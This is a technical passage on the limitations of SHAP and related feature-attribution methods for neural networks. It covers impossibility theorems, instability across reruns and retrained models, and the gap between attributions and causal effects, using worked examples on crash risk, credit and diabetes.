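Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of example into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether an attribution shows how the output would change if one column of the record changed slightly while the others stayed fixed. People often want to know this, for instance when a rejected applicant asks whether a higher income would help.

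Here are two networks that use only the speed limit:

| Speed limit (mph) | 25 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Network D | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Half the background crashes have a limit of 25 and half have 70, so both networks have a base value of 0.15. For a crash at 45 mph, both give the speed limit a SHAP value of +0.05. Yet lowering the limit to 40 reduces the predicted risk in network C and increases it in network D. The SHAP values don't reflect this difference because no filled row has a limit of 40 or 50. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states more generally that Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs on the rows that the filling rule produces.

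The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The method has to satisfy additivity, and if the model is a sum of one-column functions, each column's attribution has to depend on its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients (GradientSHAP with a fixed reference row in its usual form) have both. It also makes two assumptions:

- The background has some rows outside the small interval around the record's value, so that the model's behaviour far away can affect the attribution.
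- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain any local behaviour of interest combined with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour near the record and that number as its attribution. The proof uses the same method as the table, keeping the model fixed near the record and changing it at the background rows until the attribution equals the chosen number. Therefore, if a rule uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls, its success rates on the rising network and the falling network where it does worst add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

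This result covers the worst case and doesn't show that networks trained on real data behave like C and D, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small ReLU networks on each of five public tables and explained 20 test records per network, using Kernel SHAP with 500 sampled coalitions and 100 background rows. They then moved each numeric column by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases, both at predicting the direction of the change and at identifying the columns the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the record, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably.

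The experiment on direction is limited as evidence against SHAP because it treats a positive value as a sign that raising the column raises the output. This assumption fails even for a linear network. If a column has a weight of 0.1 and an average of 5, a record with the value 2 gets a SHAP value of −0.3, although raising the column would raise the output. Dividing −0.3 by the record's deviation from the average, −3, recovers the weight exactly, but the experiment's rule used only the attribution. Its result therefore counts against reading a SHAP value as a slope. This limitation doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every possible rule.

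The theorem concerns inferences about a model's local behaviour, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Plain gradients, which don't sum to the prediction, succeed at these inferences when the change to the input is small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on the changes of interest. For networks C and D, two runs, at 40 and 50 mph, answer the question. They also give a formula for how many runs are enough. Suppose the output can never change faster than the column does, and the auditor wants to detect any shift of 0.01 as the column moves by up to 0.05. Each run at a randomly chosen value then has a 40 percent chance of revealing the shift, and five such runs have a 92 percent chance. Moving many columns together takes far more runs, about 20,000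 for ten columns in their example. The formula also needs a limit on how steep the network can be, which an auditor rarely has for a trained MLP. This seldom matters in practice, because plotting the output over a fine grid of one column's values takes little compute.

### Large values for irrelevant columns

Marques-Silva and Huang criticize exact Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a column relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a minimal set of columns whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other columns take, and irrelevant otherwise.

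Their main example is a decision tree with four yes/no columns. It outputs 1 when column 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three columns is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the record (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Columns 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee this whatever the value of column 1, so column 1 is irrelevant. Yet with every possible row equally likely, column 1 has the largest exact Shapley value in magnitude, 0.1719, while the relevant columns get −0.1198 each.

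They then explained every row of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no columns, about a million cases. They emphasise the share of functions with at least one bad row. The share of bad cases, calculated from the same counts, is much lower for most of the failings.

| Failing | Functions with at least one case | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant column gets a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
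| An irrelevant column outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant column gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant column gets the largest value | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Most of these functions are arbitrary lookup tables, and nobody knows how often networks trained on real records behave like them. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misranking occurs in yes/no functions with any number of variables, not only in these four-column examples. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that filling absent columns from a fixed baseline looked even more problematic in initial experiments.

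### The question that a Shapley value answers

Defenders of SHAP reply that the values correctly measure something else, namely a column's average contribution over all orders. By that standard, 0.1719 is the right value for column 1 of the tree. Learning that column 1 is 0 raises the average output in seven of its eight coalitions, because the tree can output 1 only when column 1 is 0. The exception is the coalition that already contains the other three columns, where it makes no difference. The definition does not imply that a column with a large value is needed to guarantee this particular output, or that the value predicts what a small change would do.

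The reply successfully defends the mathematics but does less to justify how people use the values. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an early claim that the method gives a contribution of 0 to a feature with no influence on a prediction, and most readers would take "no influence" to describe column 1. They also argue that some coalitions should not count when the aim is to explain a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The zero-attribution example shows why such a conclusion needs a separate check.

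So the dispute is about what "important for this prediction" means. If an auditor wants to know how a record's columns moved its prediction away from the average for some population, exact marginal Shapley values give one well-defined way to divide up the difference. If the complaint is that a different value in one column would have got an applicant the loan, the auditor should change that value and run the network. If the auditor needs to know which columns were enough to determine the decision, the smallest-set analysis identifies them, although Marques-Silva and Huang concede that the amount of computation it needs is a drawback.

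## Whether the values survive a rerun or a retraining

SHAP values can describe a network accurately and still change when someone recomputes them. They may change because the explainer draws different background rows or coalitions, or because a developer retrains the network from another random starting point, which produces a different network. They may also change because the record differs slightly, as when an applicant's income rises by a few dollars. More computation can remove only the changes that come from the explainer's sampling.

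### The same network, explained twice

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often two runs of the same explainer disagree about the same prediction. They trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost models, MLPs and FT-Transformers on four public datasets. They explained each test record five times, drawing 100 new background rows from the training data each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table gives their results for FT-Transformers with Kernel SHAP.

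| Dataset | Records | Columns | Pairs of runs with different top-three columns | Pairs with a different leading column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Census income, Virginia | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The models trained on Give Me Some Credit predict who will fall seriously behind on payments. For 67.7 percent of the people in the dataset's test set, the most important column was not the same in all five runs.

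Most of this comes from the background rows. The researchers allowed enough coalitions to cover every combination of eight or ten columns, so little else could vary on three of the four datasets. Each run's values may have been exact for its own 100 background rows, but those rows are a small sample of the training data, and each sample defines a slightly different value function.

Small changes of this kind reorder columns whose attributions are close together. That may be why Give Me Some Credit did worst, since only 6.7 percent of its people fell behind on payments, so most predictions are low and the attributions are small. For several model types on this dataset, rankings varied more for confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) than for those near 0.5.

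In the worst cases, little of the explanation is stable enough to report. An FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the attribution of the credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank from first to sixth. No column was in the top three in more than three runs. This applicant was unusual, since the median record had three columns that were in the top three in at least four runs.

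### How much disagreement is a lot

Hwang and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between the attributions in two explanations. They compared each measure with a reference value from a random model. Between 24 and 49 percent of the FT-Transformer comparisons exceeded the reference for the top three columns, but the share rounded to zero for the distance. They conclude that the distance can hide instability that matters to people who read ranked lists.

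The contrast also depends on the values of the two references. For distance, the researchers' reference is the typical distance between two random splits of a total of 0.4 among the columns, with most of it going to the top third. With ten columns, this reference is at least about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance between a 100-row explanation and one that used the whole training set was 0.006 to 0.010, so a comparison could hardly exceed the reference.

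The top-three measure is the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of columns in either list that appear in both. It is 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 when none, one, two or three columns are replaced. The reference value comes from the Mallows model, which slightly shuffles a fixed ranking, with larger shuffles less likely. This value (0.298 for German Credit) is below 0.5, so replacing even one column exceeds it. The 49 percent is therefore the share of comparisons in which the two runs had different columns in their top threes.

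The two results are consistent because the attributions on Give Me Some Credit moved by small amounts that were often enough to change their order. An auditor who reports a list of the main reasons for a decision should check how often that list changes. For a finding about a single value, such as the speed limit raising a predicted risk by 0.15, the spread across runs is more useful.

### Larger backgrounds and summarised ones

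The simplest remedy is a larger background. On Give Me Some Credit, raising it from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of comparisons with different top three features from 49 to 19 percent. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so sixteen times as many rows should cut it to about a quarter. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows as the background reduced the disagreement to about zero, because no random sampling remained.

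Computing time rises in proportion to the number of background rows. One run over the 9,000 test records of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU with 100 background rows, so 1,600 rows would take about 16 days. An auditor can use a small background to screen all the records and a large one for the few records that support a finding.

Choosing the 100 rows more carefully helped less. Hwang and colleagues tried a compression method called CTE, which picks rows that together resemble the full dataset. It reduced the share of pairs with a different leading column from 42.9 to 32.0 percent on Give Me Some Credit, but made no improvement on the two smallest datasets.

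Another common choice is K-Means, a clustering method that replaces the training data with 100 typical rows. It clusters the whole training set every time and produces nearly the same summary, so the explanations hardly change between runs. But they can be further from the explanations computed with the full background, because a typical row may not reflect the variation among the rows it replaces.

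Suppose a network computes max(0, x − 1), and the background has two rows, x = 0 and x = 2. The outputs are 0 and 1, so the base value is 0.5, and a record with x = 2 gets a SHAP value of 0.5. If K-Means merges the two rows into one with x = 1, the base value becomes 0 and the SHAP value becomes 1. Every rerun will return 1, twice the value from the full background.

On Give Me Some Credit, explanations computed with a K-Means background were on average three to eight times as far from the full-background explanations as those computed with random rows. The comparison is clearest for the decision tree, where the top three features differed from the full-background top three in 89 percent of K-Means explanations and 6 percent of random-row explanations. It is less reliable for the neural networks because the researchers computed the full-background values in a separate run. The predictions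 implied by the two runs differed by as much as 0.216 for the FT-Transformer, so part of the gap may come from differences between the networks in the two runs.

Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but it doesn't make the SHAP values more accurate. Each run uses the same background sample, and another seed could have ranked a different column first.

### When the coalitions are random too

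With more columns, Kernel SHAP cannot evaluate every coalition, so it samples them, which adds a second source of change. *Shaping Up SHAP*, a 2024 conference paper by Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, traced the method's instability to how it picks this sample. They group coalitions into layers. Layer 1 holds those with one column present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on.

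Kernel SHAP groups coalitions into layers, where layer k holds those with k columns present or k absent. With 15 columns and 1,200 coalitions, it evaluates all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2, then draws the other 960 at random from layers 3 to 7, even though all 910 in layer 3 would fit. A variant called ST-SHAP evaluates all of layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. If the auditor chooses a number of coalitions that exactly fills whole layers, such as 240, there is no random draw and every run gives the same answer.

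The tests covered eight datasets and models that included MLPs. Each record was explained 20 times, and the four most important columns were picked each time. With complete layers, all 20 runs for a record picked the same four columns. The explanations matched the models' outputs about as well as those from ordinary Kernel SHAP.

Repeatable values can still be wrong. Kelodjou and colleagues suggest using layer 1 alone, which needs only two coalitions per column. In their tests on MLPs, the layer 1 values ranked the columns in a similar order to the exact SHAP values, with an average rank correlation between 0.79 and 0.96 on five datasets. The sizes agreed less consistently, with an average R² of 0.99 on house prices and 0.41 on census income.

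"Shaping Up SHAP" proves that using only layer 1, the coalitions containing one column or all but one, satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency, so the attributions still add up correctly. The layer 1 formula does not satisfy the null-player property, which requires a value of 0 for any column the network ignores. For example, a network with four columns might output x₁x₂x₃ and ignore x₄. For the record (1, 1, 1, 1) against a background of zeros, the exact Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the first three columns and 0 for x₄. Layer 1 gives 0.375 to each of the first three and −0.125 to x₄, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the network uses x₄. Running Kernel SHAP with more coalitions is safer than fixing a small sample so that reruns match.

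ST-SHAP also does not change how the background rows are chosen. On wide tables, an auditor has to control both the sampled coalitions and the background rows. Hwang and colleagues explained MLPs and FT-Transformers on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 columns, using 1,024 coalitions and keeping only ten non-zero attributions. The top-ranked column differed between two runs in 34 to 38 percent of comparisons, and the top three differed in about 80 percent. The experiment did not separate the effects of the coalitions and the background.

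### Why retraining moves the credit

If two columns carry nearly the same information, networks can rely on them in very different proportions with almost no loss of accuracy. Suppose two columns each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and the outcome is their average plus noise with a variance of 1. The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which give an average squared error of 1. A network that uses only one of the columns, whichever it is, has an error of 1.01. On most test sets, that difference would be too small to detect.

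For a record where both columns are 1 and the background average is 0, the exact marginal SHAP values for the three networks are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively.

Training does little to determine how a model splits weight between two highly correlated features. In a linear model of two standardized features with a correlation of 0.98, gradient descent corrects an error in the sum of their weights 99 times as fast as an error in the difference, because changing the difference hardly affects the predictions. A difference left over from the random starting weights can therefore remain when training stops.

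Conditional values shrink this difference but don't remove it. They are 0.51 and 0.49 for the network that uses only the first column, and 0.49 and 0.51 for the network that uses only the second. The values barely change, but the ranking of the two columns flips.

### Why no ranking can have everything

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this observation into a theorem about rankings of columns by overall importance, such as the mean absolute SHAP value. It defines three properties:

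- A ranking is faithful to a network if it puts one column above another whenever that network gives the first a larger importance.
- A ranking is stable if it stays the same for every network the training procedure can produce.
- A ranking is complete if it decides every pair of columns, with no ties.

The proof starts with two columns, A and B, that two trained networks rank in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A, and a stable ranking keeps A first for both networks. But one of the networks gives B the larger importance, so the ranking is not faithful to that network. If such a pair exists, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

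The theorem therefore depends on how often networks disagree about a pair. If two columns are perfectly interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each comes first in half of the networks. Real columns are rarely perfectly interchangeable, and a high correlation makes their ranking unreliable only when they also have similar importance. In the paper's tests on measurements of breast tumours, the perimeter and area of the largest cells had a correlation of 0.98, and boosted-tree models put them in the less common order 48 percent of the time. The average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but very different importance, and their order flipped only 2 percent of the time. On LendingClub loans, the correlated columns never swapped places.

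### How often it happens

For the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each and looked at pairs of columns with a correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10 percent of the models ranked the two columns in the less common order. At least one pair was unstable in 52 of the datasets (68 percent). The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 columns and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

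They describe 68 percent as a lower bound, because 20 models often miss an unstable pair. The opposite error is also likely. If a pair has a 5 percent chance of being in the less common order, at least three of 20 models will show that order about 7.5 percent of the time. With 30 such pairs, the chance that at least one looks unstable is about 90 percent if they are independent. A dataset is counted if even one pair is flagged, so wide tables would often be counted even if all their pairs were fairly stable.

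In the tumour data, 162 of the 435 pairs of columns (37 percent) were unstable across 50 XGBoost models. Each model had its own split into training and test data, so the researchers averaged SHAP values over different people for each model. When they kept the training and test data fixed and changed only the seed, 102 pairs (23 percent) were unstable. An auditor should explain the same records with every model, or the comparison will mix changes in the models with changes in the records.

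These results all concern boosted trees. In the paper's neural network experiment, which used 20 MLPs on the same tumour data, 380 of the 435 feature pairs (87 percent) were unstable. The perimeter and area columns swapped places in 40 percent of the networks. The 87 percent overstates the effect of retraining alone if each MLP also had its own test set, as the paper's general description of its experiments implies.

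Kernel SHAP's own noise explains only a small part of the instability. When the researchers explained one MLP 20 times, each time with a different set of 50 background rows, 11 percent of the pairs were unstable. With 200 rows, 4 percent were unstable. The perimeter and area columns never swapped.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern on their two smallest datasets, where retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. On the two large datasets, rerunning the explainer changed them more. The tumour results fit the small-data pattern, since that dataset has only 569 records. A developer with tens of thousands of records may stabilise the values more by using a larger background sample than by training more networks.

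### Averaging over models

*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes giving up completeness. Its method, DASH, trains several models from different seeds, computes each column's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. Interchangeable columns then have nearly equal averages, so the auditor reports a tie.

On simulated data, averaging over 25 XGBoost models reduced how often correlated columns swapped order from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. In the tumour data, the order of the perimeter and area columns still flipped 30 percent of the time with 25 models, and never with 50. The result for 50 is weak evidence because the experiment had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 distinct models would use the same ones and give the same order.

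Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, also refit the model many times, but they score columns for consistency as well as size. They draw a random sample of the records with replacement, fit a model, compute SHAP values for the records left out, and add up each column's absolute values. After many repetitions, column j gets the score

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

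where P₀ is the share of fits in which the column's total is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals and s is the standard deviation of all the totals.

The test of RoSHAP used XGBoost and simulated data with 600 records and 1,000 columns, ten of which carried real information. A single fit ranked four of those ten columns in its top ten and gave the most informative one a score of zero. RoSHAP ranked seven of them in its top ten with 1,000 fits and eight with ten fits, so a few refits may be enough to find most of the useful columns.

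Their mathematical argument for using so few refits is less convincing because it assumes that a column's attributions vary independently from record to record. But a model that doesn't use a column gives it an attribution of zero for every record, which is the event that P₀ counts.

The score can also rank a less important column above a more important one. A column with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 4, while a column with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 10. If two columns swap credit from one fit to the next, both have a large standard deviation and can fall in the ranking, even if the pair matters more than anything else. Xiang and colleagues designed the score for choosing stable predictors, such as genes worth testing in a laboratory, and it suits that purpose better than auditing.

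### What averaging gives up

SHAP values averaged over networks do not describe any one network. In the two-column example, half of the networks might give the columns (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), for an average of (0.5, 0.5). If the deployed network uses only the first column, the average still gives 0.5 to the second, and an explanation based on it would give a rejected applicant a reason that played no part in the decision.

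The average also doesn't show how the networks differ. It could be (0.5, 0.5) whether every network split the credit equally or none did. The auditor can show the difference by reporting the spread alongside the average.

The auditor can also report the two columns as a group. Their attributions sum to 1 in all three example networks, so the group's value is stable even though the individual values are not. This doesn't show which column the network uses, but the auditor may not need to know if both measure the same thing. It matters for ZIP code and income, because using one may be lawful and using the other not.

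A developer can also remove the conflict by deploying all the networks and averaging their predictions. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging the networks' signed SHAP values then gives the exact SHAP values of the deployed ensemble. This doesn't hold for DASH's averages of absolute values, which can be larger than the ensemble's absolute SHAP values.

An audit of one finished network should put that network's own SHAP values first. Retrained networks help the auditor judge whether a finding would survive the next update. If a column ranks first in the deployed network but in only half of the retrained ones, the finding is about this network rather than the training data.

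### Slightly different records

People with nearly the same record would expect nearly the same explanation. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, test this with counterfactuals, which are altered copies of a record that get a different decision from the model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Use DiCE, a program that searches for plausible counterfactuals, on a record with several random seeds.
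2. Pool the results, remove duplicates and keep the K nearest to the original.
3. Compute SHAP values for the original and its counterfactuals on the log-odds scale, with the same background rows for all of them.
4. Measure how far each column's attribution moved, and combine the changes into one instability score for the record.

The study applied the procedure to an MLP, a logistic regression and several tree-based models on four datasets from fairness research, and compared the scores across groups of people. It reports that small, realistic changes to a record can shift the attributions a lot. Using the same background for every copy keeps the rerun noise described above out of the score.

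Some of the shift is unavoidable. A counterfactual has a different decision from the original, so its log-odds must differ too. The attributions add up to the prediction, so their sum must change by the same amount. Even a logistic regression will get a positive score, although its attributions follow directly from its weights.

The attributions of the columns whose inputs did not change are more informative. In a logistic regression they stay exactly the same on the log-odds scale, but in a network with interactions they can move. In the earlier network max(0, x₁ − x₂), the exact SHAP value of x₂ was −0.5 for the record (2, 1). If only x₁ changes, from 2 to 0.5, the SHAP value of x₂ becomes −0.25, because there is less for x₂ to subtract from. This shift correctly describes the network, and it means that the explanation for one person may not carry over to a similar person.

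Käsbohrer and colleagues also report each record's distance from the decision boundary, which helps when comparing groups. If one group's records lie closer to the boundary, its counterfactuals need smaller changes, and its scores differ from another group's even if the network treats both alike.

### How many runs settle an order

Reruns and retrained networks both give the auditor a set of values for each column. To compare two columns, the auditor subtracts one value from the other in every run. Let Δ be the average difference, σ its standard deviation and M the number of runs. The test statistic is

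$$t = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma / \sqrt{M}}$$

The number of runs required depends on the ratio Δ/σ, and halving the ratio quadruples the number of runs. The table assumes that the differences are normally distributed. Its last column uses a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Δ/σ | Chance that one run gives the wrong order | Runs needed for the average to be right 95% of the time | Runs needed for an 80% chance of a significant difference |
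|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 16% | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 | 34 |
| 0.15 | 44% | about 120 | about 350 |

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives the formula behind the table's third column, M ≥ 2.71·σ²/Δ², and reports a Δ/σ ratio of about 0.15 for perimeter and area. An average of 120 models would probably order these two features correctly, but the auditor could not tell whether it had. The table's last column is the better guide for an auditor who wants to state that one feature matters more than another.

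Suppose that across ten retrained networks, the mean absolute SHAP value of the speed limit is on average 0.01 higher than that of lighting, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.02. Then t is 1.6, below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level with ten runs. The auditor can train about 24 more networks or report that the order is uncertain.

The paper's workflow tests pairs with only five models and a threshold of 1.96, which is meant for large samples. With five models, the threshold should be 2.78, and using 1.96 would declare a difference between two equally important columns about 12 percent of the time. The paper also states that a pair above 1.96 will flip at most about 2.5 percent of the time. But by its own formula, a pair that just reaches 1.96 with 25 models has a ratio of 0.39, and a single model would misorder it 35 percent of the time. A significant difference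 between averages describes the training procedure and doesn't make any one network's ranking reliable.

A simpler check, which needs no assumption about the distribution, is whether every run puts two columns in the same order. If the columns are tied, five runs will all agree by chance one time in 16, or 6 percent, and six runs will do so about 3 percent of the time. It therefore takes at least six agreeing runs to support an order at the 5 percent level.

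Rerunning SHAP on one network takes little compute, and the auditor can also reduce σ directly. When Kernel SHAP covers every coalition, averaging ten runs with 100 random background rows each gives the same values as one run with all 1,000 rows, but the separate runs also show the spread. A larger background cannot reduce the spread between retrained networks, so the only remedy is to train more of them. TabPFN has no training step to repeat, but the auditor can fit it on resampled context rows.

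Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a ranking the order from a single run is reliable. They explain a record 50 times, estimate the distribution of each column's attribution, and compute the distance between columns' distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If two distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, the distance is 0.55 when their averages are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 when they are two apart. The ranking is k-stable if every pair among the top k columns is at least a chosen distance apart. More reruns make the estimate of k more precise but don't raise k, because it describes a single run, not an average of runs.

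They tested tree-based models, logistic regression and support vector machines, but no neural networks. On two of their four datasets, SHAP gave the same values, and therefore the same ranking, in every run. One of these was Diabetes, where Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features for an FT-Transformer differed in 30 percent of comparisons. The two studies used different procedures as well as different models. Hwang and colleagues drew a new background for every run, whereas with a fixed background nothing is random when the explainer covers every coalition of the eight columns. If an auditor measures stability without varying the background rows, the result will be stable by construction.

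Testing every pair of columns in a 40-column table takes 780 tests, and at the 5 percent level about 39 of them would show a difference even if all the columns were equally important. The auditor should decide in advance which pairs a finding depends on and test only those, or divide the 5 percent by the number of pairs tested.

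## Why a correct attribution is still not a causal effect

An auditor can have exact SHAP values that stay the same across every rerun and retraining and still not know what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. Editing the speed limit in a crash record from 50 to 30 mph changes one input to the network, while replacing the signs on the road changes how people drive and perhaps how badly they get hurt. Marginal SHAP values, and Janzing and colleagues' argument for using them, concern only changes to the network's inputs.

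For column j, with the other columns written x₋ⱼ, editing the input changes the prediction by

$$f(x_j', x_{-j}) - f(x_j, x_{-j})$$

The causal effect of the same change on the outcome Y is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j')] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_j = x_j)]$$

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone sets the variable to a value. Ordinary conditioning instead averages Y over the records that happen to have that value. Y does not appear in the first formula and influences f only through training, which rewards the network for using anything that correlates with Y.

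### No effect, but a large attribution

In a causal graph, an arrow points from each cause to each of its effects. One such graph has three variables, with arrows from impact speed to severe injury and to whether a tow truck removed the car. Towing happens after the crash, so it has no effect on the injury. Impact speed is a confounder because it influences both towing and injury.

Suppose half of all crashes are fast. The risk of severe injury is 0.30 in fast crashes and 0.05 in slow ones, and tow trucks remove the car after 90 percent of fast crashes and 10 percent of slow ones. If the police do not record impact speed, a network that predicts well from the "towed" column outputs 0.275 for towed cars (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05) and 0.075 for the rest. The base value is 0.175, so a towed car gets a SHAP value of +0.10. This value is exact, and every retrained network would give about the same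 value. But if the city banned tow trucks, the share of severe injuries would stay at 0.175.

Recording the confounder helps only if the network uses it. Suppose the police record whether a crash was fast, and tow trucks remove every car from a fast crash and none from a slow one. The two columns are identical, so a network that uses only "towed" predicts as well as one that uses only speed. For the network that uses only "towed", a towed car's SHAP values are +0.125 for towing and 0 for speed. This error comes from redundancy between the columns and can occur with no hidden variable.

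### A real cause with an attribution of zero

Now take a chain in which the speed limit affects impact speed, the mediator, and impact speed affects injury. Suppose half the crashes happen on roads with a 30 mph limit and half on roads with a 50 mph limit. On each type of road, half the cars hit at 5 mph below the limit and half at 15 mph below. The risk of severe injury is one percentage point per mph of impact speed, so a network that has both columns can predict it perfectly with f = 0.01 × impact speed.

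For a crash at 45 mph on a 50 mph road, the network predicts a risk of 0.45, and the base value is 0.30. SHAP gives impact speed +0.15 and the speed limit 0, because the network ignores the speed limit. Yet lowering the limit to 30 mph would cut the average impact speed by 20 mph and the average risk by 0.20. If the developer deleted the impact-speed column and retrained the network, the speed limit would get +0.10 for the same crash, even though the road had not changed.

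*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) gives a medical version, in which a gene makes people more likely to smoke and smoking causes lung cancer. If the network uses only smoking, marginal SHAP gives the gene a value of zero. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) shows that in such a chain the first variable adds no information about the outcome once the mediator is known, even though changing it changes the outcome. The problem is therefore not limited to SHAP, because any method that scores a column by what it adds to the others can miss a cause that works through them.

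### A harmless input with the wrong sign

An input can also be useful because it corrects another input. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes adds 40 to the reading, and each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes.

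Under the simulation's formula, a glucose reading of 135 after 60 units of carbohydrate implies a 66 percent chance of diabetes. After 110 units, the same reading implies less than 0.1 percent, because breakfast alone explains it. An accurate network therefore lowers its prediction as carbohydrate rises, and the Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective. This happens because glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes (here carbohydrate and diabetes) that become linked once its value is known. In a second simulation, with body mass index (BMI), average blood sugar and glucose as inputs, the Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, even though it raises the risk of diabetes in the simulated data.

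### A simulation with known effects

In real data nobody knows the true effects, so *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* uses simulated data on 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues wrote the article, which is part of the SHAP documentation. The model received eight columns, but not how much each customer needs the product or how many bugs they ran into.

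Researchers trained XGBoost on simulated data and compared its SHAP values with the true effects, which they found by rerunning the simulation with one column fixed at different values.

| Column | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | small, positive | larger discounts lower the prediction |
| Ad spend | none | more spending raises the prediction |
| Bugs reported | none | more reports raise the prediction |
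| Sales calls | positive | positive, but too small |
| Economy | positive | positive, close to the true effect |

The first three columns in this table were also the top three in the global importance ranking. A manager who used the ranking to decide what to change would have started with one column whose sign is wrong and two that have no effect.

The simulation's code shows why the discount appears to lower renewal. One unit of product need, which is about one standard deviation, adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal, while the largest possible discount adds only 0.175. Salespeople give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less, so a large discount mostly signals a customer who is likely to leave. Many bug reports, by contrast, tend to signal a customer who is likely to renew, because customers who need the product use it more and report more of the bugs they find.

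The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or whose product had a recent upgrade, and both of these raise renewal. Neither confounder is hidden, since the model had columns for usage and upgrades. But ad spend summarises the two in one number, and XGBoost tends to use such summaries because it favours simple models. This is the towing example with redundant columns. It is the most dangerous of the errors, as Dillon and colleagues point out, because nobody would find it odd that advertising increases renewals.

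Sales calls illustrate mediation. By the simulation's formulas, each extra call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, 0.105 by increasing the customer's interactions with the company, and about 0.126 by increasing the need for the product. The model also had interactions as an input, and SHAP assigned most of the credit to that column. In a second model with sales calls as the only input, the SHAP values were much closer to the true effect.

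The SHAP values for the economy column match its causal effect because the simulation draws that column independently of every other variable, including the hidden ones. These results come from boosted trees, but a neural network trained on the same table would learn from the same correlations. A more accurate network would probably rely less on ad spend, since the true drivers are in the table, but its SHAP values for the discount would still not match the discount's causal effect.

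### Double machine learning

When the confounders are in the table, an auditor can estimate an effect without relying on the way the network divides the credit. Double machine learning does this for one column at a time. For ad spend it works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the other columns, and subtract its predictions. What is left, T̃, is the part of ad spend that the other columns do not explain.
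2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same columns, and subtract its predictions to get Ỹ.
3. Regress Ỹ on T̃. The slope estimates the average effect of ad spend:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde T_i\,\tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde T_i^2}$$

The towing example shows why this works when the police record speed. Among fast crashes, the first model predicts a 0.9 chance of towing, so T̃ is 0.1 for a towed car and −0.9 for one that drove away. The second model correctly predicts an injury risk of 0.30 for both groups, so Ỹ averages zero in each and the slope is zero.

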